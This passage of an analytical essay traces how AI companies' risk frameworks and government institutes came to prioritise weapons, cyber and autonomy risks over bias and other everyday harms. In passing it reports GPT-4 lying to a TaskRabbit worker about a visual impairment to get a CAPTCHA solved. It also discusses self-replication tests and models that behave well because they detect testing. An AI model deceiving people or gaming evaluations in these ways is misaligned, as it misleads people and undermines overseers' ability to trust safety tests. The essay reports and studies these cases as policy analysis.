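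OpenAI reported the result in the system card appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which called autonomous replication "speculative" and concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of it. In the best-known episode from the same tests, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it falsely claimed to have a visual impairment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a later re-reading, points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone, and that the model's more complex plans often failed. The test showed that GPT-4 could deceive a person when people set up the situation, but it gave little evidence of a model acting by itself.

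The test mattered more as a precedent. A leading company had let a small non-profit with roots in the safety community check for a danger nobody had observed, and had published the result.

### How twelve risks became four

In March 2023, OpenAI still treated both everyday harms and speculative dangers as safety risks. The GPT-4 system card listed 12 areas of risk, including bias and unequal treatment (which OpenAI called harms of representation and allocation), privacy, economic effects and overreliance on the model, as well as weapons, cybersecurity and "risky emergent behaviors", the heading for ARC's test. More than 50 outside experts had examined the model, with backgrounds including fairness, law, education and healthcare.

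OpenAI admitted that its choice of experts had affected what they found. Most were highly educated and had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and the company thought its recruitment had probably favoured the risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". OpenAI thus came close to conceding the narrowness claim, but about a broader elite than the safety community. The admission also came with a list that included the harms critics say the safety community ignores.

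Nine months after the system card, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked only four categories, each with a counterpart among the card's 12 areas. Areas with no matching category, such as bias, privacy and economic effects, got no threshold. A system card describes every kind of problem in a model, but the framework covered only catastrophes. Some risks could now stop a release because OpenAI had written a separate, more binding document for catastrophes.

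The best guide to the reasoning behind that decision is a paper that appeared between the two documents. In May 2023 Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, proposed that developers test their most capable models for dangerous capabilities, and for any tendency to use them harmfully, before training or releasing them further. They listed nine capabilities:

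- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
- AI development
- awareness of the model's own situation
- self-proliferation, meaning that the model can escape its environment, earn money and run copies of itself

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) defines a risk as extreme if it could, for example, kill tens of thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Harm on that scale is far short of extinction, and someone who rejects longtermism could accept the definition.

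The paper's scope explains much of what the later frameworks omit. Shevlane and his co-authors left out harms from models that do important tasks incompetently, because existing tests of accuracy and robustness were more relevant to those. They also left out structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because testing a model reveals little about them. They noted that evaluations of racial and gender bias already existed and said they wanted to extend the toolbox. A critic can accept these reasons and still object that companies later tied release decisions only to the new tests.

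On the narrow count, five of the paper's 21 authors (24%) belong to the community. Two were from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began as part of FHI, and one each came from ARC, CSER and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. On the broad count, at least 11 (52%) belong, because several of the company researchers had earlier worked at FHI or similar organisations. Outsiders also took part, including Yoshua Bengio, who had made his name in mainstream machine learning, and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind, who had published a paper on the case against effective altruism.

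Company staff outnumbered either of those groups. Thirteen of the 21 authors (62%) worked for the three companies that would soon publish frameworks: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. A critic might see this as evidence of how far the community had spread into the industry. It also means that the companies' own researchers helped write the text, rather than receiving it from outside.

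A survey from the same spring found near-unanimity among people in these circles. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 experts what companies trying to build AGI should do, and 51 replied, about half of them from such companies. Of those who answered the question on dangerous-capability evaluations, 98% agreed that companies should carry them out, and nobody disagreed. All seven authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew, and recommended including people from safety engineering, aviation, nuclear power and the social study of science in future surveys. They also suspected that abstract wording had made agreement easier. The survey is therefore good evidence of a consensus in a small network several months before the first framework,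 but not of what experts in general thought.

### The first thresholds

Shevlane and his co-authors had urged developers to write internal policies on extreme risks, and Anthropic published one within four months. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A model that reached a new level would need stronger security and safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not provide them in time. The company thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly with the tests for autonomy, and said ARC's proposal for such policies had inspired its approach.

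A team led by the MIT computer scientist Aleksander Madry produced OpenAI's framework, which rated each category as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if every rating was medium or below with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if none was critical. Google DeepMind's framework defined "critical capability levels" in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Allan Dafoe, one of the three people who announced that framework, had founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and co-written both the 2018 report and the 2023 paper.

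| Framework | Misuse threshold | Autonomy threshold | Place of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks | Passes half of a set of tasks that are early signs of self-replication | No threshold; a catastrophe means, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
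| OpenAI, December 2023 | Separate four-step scales for CBRN threats and cyberattack | A four-step scale; at the top, a model can survive and copy itself with little human direction | No threshold; the definition of catastrophic risk includes existential risk |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Significantly helps amateurs or experts with biological threats, or enables serious cyberattacks | Acquires resources and uses them to run copies of itself on rented hardware | No threshold; the general aim is to prevent severe harm |

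All eight domains in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks correspond to entries in Shevlane and colleagues' list of nine capabilities. The figure of hundreds of billions of dollars also reappears in Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions of catastrophe. A round number is weak evidence of copying, and almost anyone would list broad headings such as cybersecurity. Self-replication is stronger evidence because it is an unusual thing to measure and had little place in ordinary product safety, yet all three companies adopted it within 14 months of ARC's test of GPT-4.

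No framework has a threshold for extinction, and the companies could hardly have written one, since a test can look only for abilities that might lead to it. Extinction came into these documents as a reason to test for autonomy and for help with weapons, which can also worry people who think the risk of extinction is absurd.

When the companies adopted autonomy thresholds, they based them more on expectation than on experience. In August 2024 OpenAI ran replication tasks on a newer model, GPT-4o, and published the results in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The tasks included loading an open language model on a rented cloud account. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but failed the full tasks in all 100 trials. A threshold so far beyond the abilities of existing models could not have come from a record of incidents. It had to come from theory, which the community could supply.

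### How well each history fits the critique

The agenda claim fits autonomy best. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued for years that capable AI systems would seek resources and resist shutdown. An organisation from the same circles designed a test for autonomy, and Anthropic credited that organisation by name when it wrote the first threshold. The agenda claim requires earlier writings, a later policy and a documented link between them, and autonomy has all three. This evidence doesn't show that the companies adopted the threshold against their own judgement, because their staff helped to develop the idea.

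The critique only partly fits misuse uplift. The reasoning came from biologists, arms-control specialists and governments, and Urbina's paper shows that such people were turning to AI without the community's help. Members of the community brought the subject to AI companies early, but their main text on it barely covered biological weapons. Without the community, companies would probably still have worried about models that help people make weapons, perhaps a year or two later and in different terms.

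The worry about extinction came from Turing, Wiener and Good, but the claim that preventing it should be a research priority came largely from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the organisations around them. The critique is right about the origin of that priority, though it reached the frameworks only indirectly, through thresholds for other things.

The authorship counts don't reliably reflect these differences. The main text on misuse has a larger share of community authors than the main text on autonomy, even though the community's influence on the autonomy thresholds is easier to document. The two categories differ in whether anyone outside the community had already developed the idea.

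| Category | Earliest source | Decisive text | Authors tied to the safety community | Fit with the critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Turing's lecture (1951) | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | 1 of 1 | Strong for the research priority, none for the underlying worry |
| Misuse uplift | Biologists' Asilomar meeting (1975) and dual-use policy after 2001 | Brundage and colleagues (2018) for AI in general; Urbina and co-authors (2022) for weapons | 12 to 17 of 26; 0 of 4 | Partial: borrowed reasoning, applied early to AI by the community |
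| Autonomy | Turing's lecture (1951) for loss of control; ARC's GPT-4 test (2023) for self-replication by a language model | Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | 5 to at least 11 of 21 | Strong: community theory, a community-designed test and an acknowledged link to the first threshold |

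## Did companies, governments and other scientists shape the list for their own reasons?

Even where the safety community supplied an idea, companies and governments may have adopted it for reasons of their own. Four rival explanations make different predictions about which risks should get onto the list and stay there:

- Security interest. Defence and intelligence officials worked on weapons and cyberattacks long before language models existed. If their needs shaped the list, those two risks should survive a change of government, bias should drop out, and an AI takeover should get less attention.
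- Commercial interest. Developers should favour risks that cost them little today, prefer voluntary policies to laws, and drop a category when it threatens a product.
- Independent scientific concern. Researchers with no ties to the community should name much the same dangers when someone asks them.
- Measurability. The list should contain whatever a laboratory can test on a single model and leave out whatever it can't.

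Several of these could be true at once, so the informative cases are those where the predictions differ.

### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, for instance by funding a competition for ways to reduce it.

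The security explanation predicts most of this, including the addition of fraud and sexual images of children to the institute's remit, which the agenda claim cannot explain. Both are everyday harms in the sense used here, and the companies' thresholds do not cover them. They came in through a new criminal misuse team, which the institute ran with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Apparently, a harm from ordinary use could count as a security risk if it was already a serious crime, which ruled out discrimination because British law treats it mainly as a civil matter.

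The explanation fits autonomy less well. Kyle cited the warning in the international report chaired by Bengio that risks might come "from the models themselves", and he called the institute critical to dealing with them. Either security officials took loss of control more seriously than the explanation predicts, or the institute had inherited the subject from its founders.

Kyle also gave an economic reason for the changes, saying they would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy". Fortune (2025) said this echoed other politicians' calls to be less risk-averse about AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. AI Now interpreted the AI Security Institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a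 turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

Four months later, the Trump administration announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that the American institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", but the new centre would still test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted the group's president calling the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name".

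Lutnick's list was narrower than Kyle's. It left out loss of control, and it mentioned covert behaviour by AI systems only as a danger from foreign models. This is close to what the security explanation predicts, and it fits the fact that the idea of misuse uplift came from biosecurity.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruism of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission, as Forlini and a colleague reported. Yet the Trump administration kept cyber and biological testing, and in 2026 it expanded voluntary oversight of advanced models after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials. Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax, but the two misuse categories survived under a government hostile to the movement alleged to have sponsored them.

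The administration seems to have been less tolerant of people than of categories. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that the AI researcher Collin Burns lost his job as head of CAISI in April, four days after starting. Khanna wrote that many believed the reason was the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer, but he did not claim to have proof.

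The test is imperfect because CAISI inherited methods and staff from the institute it replaced, and Paul Christiano, who has worked across much of the safety community, leads safety there. The misuse categories have survived, which shows that they no longer need the movement's political support, but not that American officials would have started testing language models for them in 2023 without that support.

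### What the companies stood to gain

The commercial explanation is partly that focusing on future catastrophes cost companies less than addressing present harms would have. When the first three frameworks came out, every threshold that required a developer to hold back a model lay beyond what existing models could do, so a company could promise to act on them and go on selling its products. A threshold for biased output would have applied immediately. Victims of present harms can also sue, which isn't possible for a pandemic that hasn't happened. Strict safety rules may also favour the largest developers, which can afford the staff to comply. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing such rules as a strategy of "regulatory capture".

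California's SB 1047 tested the capture theory. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared most start-ups, and under the theory the largest developers should have supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, supported it. The industry has since financed political committees that oppose strict regulation. Some developers may see an advantage in such laws, but most of the largest have not acted that way.

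This reply is weaker than it seems, because a company that cares mainly about profit could publish a voluntary framework for its reputation and then fight any law that would let someone else enforce it. Commercial interest therefore explains well why the frameworks mostly let developers set their own thresholds and judge their own results. It explains the choice of risks less well, because it gives a company no reason to pick biological weapons over some other distant danger. The chosen risks have also become a burden on developers. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold.

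Some people suspect that the warnings are advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), an opinion column against the calls for a slowdown, shows how hard all these suspicions are to reconcile. It hints that Musk wants "anticompetitive regulatory capture", but also mocks Amodei and Altman for telling customers that their product may kill them, which it considers a terrible way to sell anything.

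Senator Bernie Sanders made a commercial version of the narrowness claim. In a September 2026 speech quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, he said that "a handful of the richest people in the world" had made virtually all the decisions about AI's development. If he is right, the small group that decided was the companies' owners, some of whom have no sympathy for effective altruism.

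### Scientists outside the community

The best-known evidence for independent concern is that two people who helped create modern AI changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He no longer thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. Yoshua Bengio began to warn about loss of control the same year, when he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal by researchers at MIRI. Both men had made their reputations in neural networks decades before the community had any money to give. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for that work, thinks the fear is badly mistaken, so expertise alone does not produce the worry.

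Scientists can also have careers independent of a community and still draw on its ideas. Bostrom, Russell and others had made the case in public for years before Hinton and Bengio took it up. Bengio's institute in Montreal had also received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Hinton and Bengio added the judgement that the arguments had become urgent, based on what the latest models could do.

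The same goes for the May 2023 statement that called mitigating the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". The Center for AI Safety, which is part of the community, wrote and circulated it. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei, and many of the academics had no connection to the community. It was a single sentence that compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war and named no mechanism or remedy, so people could sign it for very different reasons.

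Surveys of AI researchers reach well beyond famous names. The most cited is the late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One version of its extinction question asked how likely progress in AI was to wipe out humanity or cause "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received that version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean above the median. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that, across several versions of the question, 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

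A median of 5% is far below the 25% that AI safety leaders gave in February 2026, though the two questions differed. Even so, 5% is a very high chance of humanity ending. The typical AI researcher seems to consider extinction unlikely but possible, which supports putting the risk on a list but not the community's estimate of its size.

The results depend heavily on who answers. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The survey of researchers had a better method, since it invited people based on their publications, but people worried about AI may have been more willing to reply. The group that ran it, AI Impacts, has had close ties to MIRI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author attributes doubts about its reliability to various misunderstandings. *Large language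 models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gave the question to 241 language models from 33 developers, but this does not solve the problem, because such models learn from what people, including the community, have written.

All these surveys ask only about extinction. A fairer test of the list would let experts weigh extinction-related dangers against everyday harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came close. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks over the following five years. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and may then revise their own.

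The experts rated severity from 1 to 5. Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, followed by the concentration of power at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took extra precautions, and weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, $100 billion in losses or more than a million deaths.

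This result supports the companies' choice of misuse and counts against the idea that only a small circle worries about it. But the three companies' frameworks have no threshold for the concentration of power, which scored almost the same as weapons. When each expert named three top concerns, 23.5% chose the concentration of power, second only to the 26.8% who chose weapons and cyberattacks. If expert opinion had determined the list, it would probably include such a threshold. Commercial interest is an obvious alternative explanation, because the companies writing the frameworks would hold most of that power.

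The study has two weaknesses as evidence of independence. Its definition of dangerous capabilities includes eight of the nine items that Shevlane and his co-authors proposed in 2023, omitting only long-term planning, so the experts were judging a category that people from the companies and the safety community had already assembled. The experts also rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so specialists in dangerous capabilities scored that category. The question about top concerns avoids the second problem because every expert could choose from all the risks. Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth place on that question.

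### What the public thinks

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans took the idea of an AI catastrophe seriously, but the proportion depended on the question asked. Politico's poll of 2,064 adults produced the often-repeated figure of 63%. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), that figure combines the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the last group, it would be 37%.

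| Poll in 2026 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% said likely |
| Politico, mid-September | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac, late September | How concerned people are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% were very or somewhat concerned |

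People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so these results are compatible. They also don't show how little the subject mattered to most voters before the September warnings. In The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, only 6% of 3,008 registered voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Of all those surveyed, 27% thought extinction was likely, but 25% thought so and didn't name AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who thought extinction was likely and named AI.

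The worry crosses party lines. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. Only 26% of Americans thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt. These answers are hard to treat as independent, because Politico's pollsters began work the day after Amodei's widely reported call for slower development.

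In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% of Americans said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March despite six months of news about dangerous models. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) puts that majority at 64%, but their view could reflect fears about jobs as easily as fears of extinction.

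None of this can explain the original list, since the companies wrote it in 2023 and early 2024. Public opinion matters more for what happens next, because politicians who want rules for catastrophic risks no longer need the safety community to persuade voters that such risks exist.

### What a laboratory can test

A developer can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge in a few days by asking it to solve practical laboratory problems and comparing its answers with those of specialists. The developer can then repeat the test on the next model. Measuring the model's effect on employment would mean following many employers for years and estimating what would have happened without it, while other models were also on the market. The results would arrive long after the model's release.

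Shevlane and his co-authors excluded structural risks because of this difference, OpenAI requires a tracked capability to be measurable, and Lutnick limited CAISI's tests to "demonstrable" risks. The difference is probably the simplest reason why the companies have no threshold for unemployment, and it may also help explain why they have none for the concentration of power.

Measurability doesn't explain why discrimination is missing from the list. A tester can send a hiring model 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how often the scores differ. Researchers have tested human employers this way for decades, and developers were already running bias tests on their models when the first frameworks came out. Measurability also doesn't explain why loss of control is on the list. A model that detects that it is being tested may behave well for that reason,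 so a reassuring result proves little. Possible explanations for both choices are the developers' stated criterion of severity and the interests of the people who wrote the criteria.

### How the list has changed since May 2024

If the safety community controlled the list, its favourite categories should have been the safest. The companies' revisions provide a test.

| Date | Company | Dropped or downgraded | Added |
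|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Self-replication, which now only prompts further testing | AI that could greatly speed up AI research |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Self-replication | AI that might deceive its overseers |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Persuasion, and self-replication, which became a topic for research | AI self-improvement as a category of its own |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | None | Harmful manipulation |

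All three companies had adopted thresholds for self-replication by May 2024, and within a year all three had dropped or downgraded them. Self-replication was the category the community could most clearly claim as its own. But most of the replacements also came from the community's ideas, and the companies were now looking for different early signs of the same underlying danger. The worry about AI that speeds up AI research goes back to Good's intelligence explosion, and Bostrom had warned about an AI that behaves well only until it is strong enough to stop pretending.

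Persuasion and manipulation are more informative, because OpenAI and Google moved in opposite directions on them within five months. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that it would address the problem through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Measurability explains the decision poorly, since OpenAI had already tested whether articles by GPT-4o or by people changed readers' minds more. Scientific opinion explains it no better, because "disinformation and influence" came third among the top concerns of Saeri's experts later that year.

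Commercial interest alone does not easily explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk categories but kept biological threats. In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three categories. Under the rules of the time a "high" rating would have blocked a release, so persuasion looked like the category most likely to block one. But by early 2025 OpenAI was also warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats. A company that wanted only to remove obstacles would have had at least as good a reason to drop the biological category.

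Google had much the same commercial incentives and access to the same research, yet it added harmful manipulation in September 2025 and presented the change as a product of its own research. A new legal standard may have mattered as much as that research. In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which named four risks they should always assess: CBRN threats, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Google signed it within weeks. OpenAI signed too, and later included harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet European law.

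So a regulator probably did more than either company's scientists to get manipulation back onto OpenAI's list. That counts against the idea that the safety community alone decides, but the community was still involved. Persuasion and manipulation had been on Shevlane's list since 2023, and the independent experts who led the drafting of the European code included Bengio and a researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

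## Were everyday harms pushed out of AI safety?

The first draft of the European code for AI developers, from November 2024, listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination. Under the final version, from July 2025, companies must always assess four risks, which include harmful manipulation but not discrimination. This looks like a clear case of an everyday harm being pushed out, although the record of who wanted the change fits the critique less well.

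Everyday harms could have been pushed out of AI safety in several ways. Researchers might stop calling work on discrimination "safety" research while companies continue to test for it. A company might test for it but never delay a release because of the results. Legislators might leave discrimination out of a law on frontier AI because older laws already forbid it. Money and public attention might also go elsewhere, even if no definition or law changed.

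### The word "safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe a mismatch between how AI safety researchers would define their field and how they talk about it. If asked, many would probably define AI safety as any work that reduces harm from AI, but in practice they reserve the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. The AI Alignment Forum's welcome page, for instance, gives as the main reason for the site that powerful, misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer such passages as illustrations and did not count how often each usage occurs.

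Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the narrow use of "safety" does damage indirectly, because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and whom officials call as expert witnesses. If "safety" meant reducing any harm from AI, a project on biased hiring and a project on bioterrorism would have to compete on their merits. But even this broad definition leaves out the democratic critics' main subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI, and about justice for people it has already harmed, are not naturally questions about reducing harm.

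"Pushed out" also implies that everyday harms were once part of AI safety. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) doubt that anyone in the present dispute has a prior claim. They start from safety science, the discipline behind the safety standards for cars and industrial equipment, which deals mainly with harm to health, property and the environment. By that baseline, systemic injustice, human extinction and milder psychological harms, such as low mood after heavy use of a chatbot, are all recent additions to what counts as a safety concern. This conclusion depends on the baseline, and Fearnley and Habli accept that safety scientists have other definitions.

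The British government once treated bias as part of AI safety. Fearnley and Habli quote its AI Safety Institute, which in 2024 counted biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the matters relevant to safety. A year later, ministers put "security" in the institute's name and narrowed its remit to exclude bias.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) tried to determine what safety research covers by counting papers on each topic. On 1 November 2023 they searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added more by following citations from 11 influential works. Of the 2,783 papers they found, they kept 383 and sorted them by the kind of danger each addressed. The largest group concerned noise and outliers, meaning mislabelled or unusual data that cause a system to give wrong answers.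 Other groups dealt with attackers who feed a system misleading inputs, or with machines that do damage while still learning. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, according to a summary of the study on Tech Policy Press.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than its reputation suggests. The obvious objection is that they counted a different field from the one the critics have in mind, since the critics' complaint about longtermists isn't aimed at statisticians who work on mislabelled data. The review also leaves out LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and most preprints, where much of the safety community's work appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list these omissions as limitations.

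The review is no better as evidence that everyday harms have a place in safety research. Its eight types of danger do not include discrimination, fraud or job loss, although two of them cover some privacy violations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers specific to a single application of AI, which may have removed studies of hiring or policing software. They mostly found research on unreliable systems, which is not the main concern of either camp.

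### Discrimination in Europe's code

It is easier to show that everyday harms were left out of developers' binding thresholds, because none of the first three company frameworks set a threshold for bias. Europe came closest to changing this from outside the companies.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. The code of practice describes one way to meet those duties. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but they must meet the duties either way. The European Commission had independent experts write the code and took comments on each draft from companies, campaigners and academics.

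| Version | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six listed risks |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the compulsory list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of optional risks |
| Final code, July 2025 | Providers must consider it, but decide for themselves whether it needs full treatment |

Accounts of the second draft vary because it already separated the main risks from "additional" ones. Tech Policy Press says discrimination moved from the compulsory list to the optional one in the third draft. Bertuzzi (2025), who covered the negotiations for the news service MLex, also dates the hierarchy of risks to that draft.

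The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, explained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that companies had stricter duties for compulsory risks than for optional ones. For every compulsory risk, a company had to define tiers of danger, including one it would treat as unacceptable, and have a process for withholding a model if its safeguards fell short. It had no such duties for optional risks. Outside assessors would examine only the risks that the company had selected. Civil-society groups that took part in the drafting added, in a joint letter published by CDT (2025), that companies could refuse to share information about optional risks with European firms building on their models. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant concluded that companies would no longer have to test their systems for discriminatory or racist content, as Dutch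 News' *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025) reported.

The drafters gave two reasons for the change, without denying that the optional risks were serious. First, they said other rules would deal with these risks better, including the AI Act's own chapters on finished products and the EU's laws on data protection and online platforms. Second, they said a systemic risk had to come from "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On this reading, discrimination is not a special problem of frontier AI, because a small, old model can also mark down women's job applications.

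CDT disputed both arguments. Against the one about capabilities, it cited research showing that larger language models understood African American English better but could be more prejudiced against it. The research covers one kind of prejudice in models that are now old, but it is enough to refute a general claim that bias has nothing to do with capability.

The reply about other laws is stronger. Suppose a recruitment firm uses a large model to build a product that screens job applications. Under the AI Act, the firm must manage the risks it can reduce through its product's design. If the bias comes from the underlying model, the firm can't retrain that model, and under the third draft the model's provider need not have told the firm what it did to detect bias. The law on online platforms might not help either, because its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only platforms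 and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules may therefore not cover the model's provider, which is the company that could fix the bias.

The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act also protested. In a letter to the Commission, they argued that high capability determined which models the strictest rules should cover, and that providers of those models had to deal with every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights. Kim van Sparrentak, one of the negotiators, called the change "unbelievable". But the negotiators had agreed to a definition that both sides could quote. It limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and then includes negative effects on fundamental rights.

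Under the final code, companies must include risks to fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, in their list of candidate risks. They then analyse the candidates and decide which ones are systemic. Only four risks, from CBRN threats to harmful manipulation, automatically count as systemic. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that two members of the European Parliament who chaired its working group on AI, one of them a lead negotiator of the Act, welcomed the result as a compromise and a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation.

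A critic could blame the safety community, since people close to it helped lead the drafting and the four remaining risks are ones it has long discussed. The people who objected at the time mostly blamed others. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, thought the changes aimed to reduce the burden on AI companies. Fortune (2025) linked the lawmakers' worry to heavier lobbying by American AI companies and pressure from the Trump administration.

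Lobbying alone doesn't explain why loss of control stayed on the list while discrimination was dropped. A more likely explanation combines the two accounts. By early 2025 the largest developers already had policies and tests for most of the four risks, so a code limited to those risks would require little extra work. If so, the community's influence was indirect, through company frameworks that it had helped to shape and that made some risks easier to regulate than others.

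### What American law kept and dropped

White House AI policy addressed everyday harms before it addressed the dangers of frontier models. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. Protection from algorithmic discrimination was one of its five principles, alongside safety, privacy, explanation and access to a human decision-maker. The Blueprint was only guidance, so nobody could be sued or lose a licence for ignoring it.

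Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both kinds of harm. Wang observed that "safety" in the order seemed to include everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity. But the duties that bound developers, in the provision that RAND helped to draft, concerned security and dangerous capabilities, while on civil rights the order mostly gave tasks to federal departments. The Justice Department was to report on AI in sentencing and policing, the Labor Department was to advise federal contractors on hiring software, and the housing department was to issue guidance on tenant screening.

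The firmest protection against discrimination applied to the government's own AI systems. In March 2024 the White House budget office told agencies to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination in AI that affected people's rights. An agency that could not meet the minimum requirements had to stop using the system unless it obtained a waiver or an extension. None of the companies' frameworks contained a binding condition like this for everyday harms.

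Trump's repeal of the order in January 2025 ended both the reporting duty for developers and the civil-rights programme. A new budget office memo in April kept testing and impact assessments for "high-impact" uses but dropped the separate instruction on algorithmic discrimination. That month Trump also told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, under which a practice that harms one group more than others can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate. These rules matter especially for software because it is hard to prove that anyone meant a statistical model to discriminate.

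These losses of protection are real, but the safety community did not cause them. The administration presented its policy as a defence of merit and a rejection of "engineered social agendas" in AI. It did not claim that extinction deserved more attention than these harms, and it revoked the safety community's main federal achievement in the same repeal.

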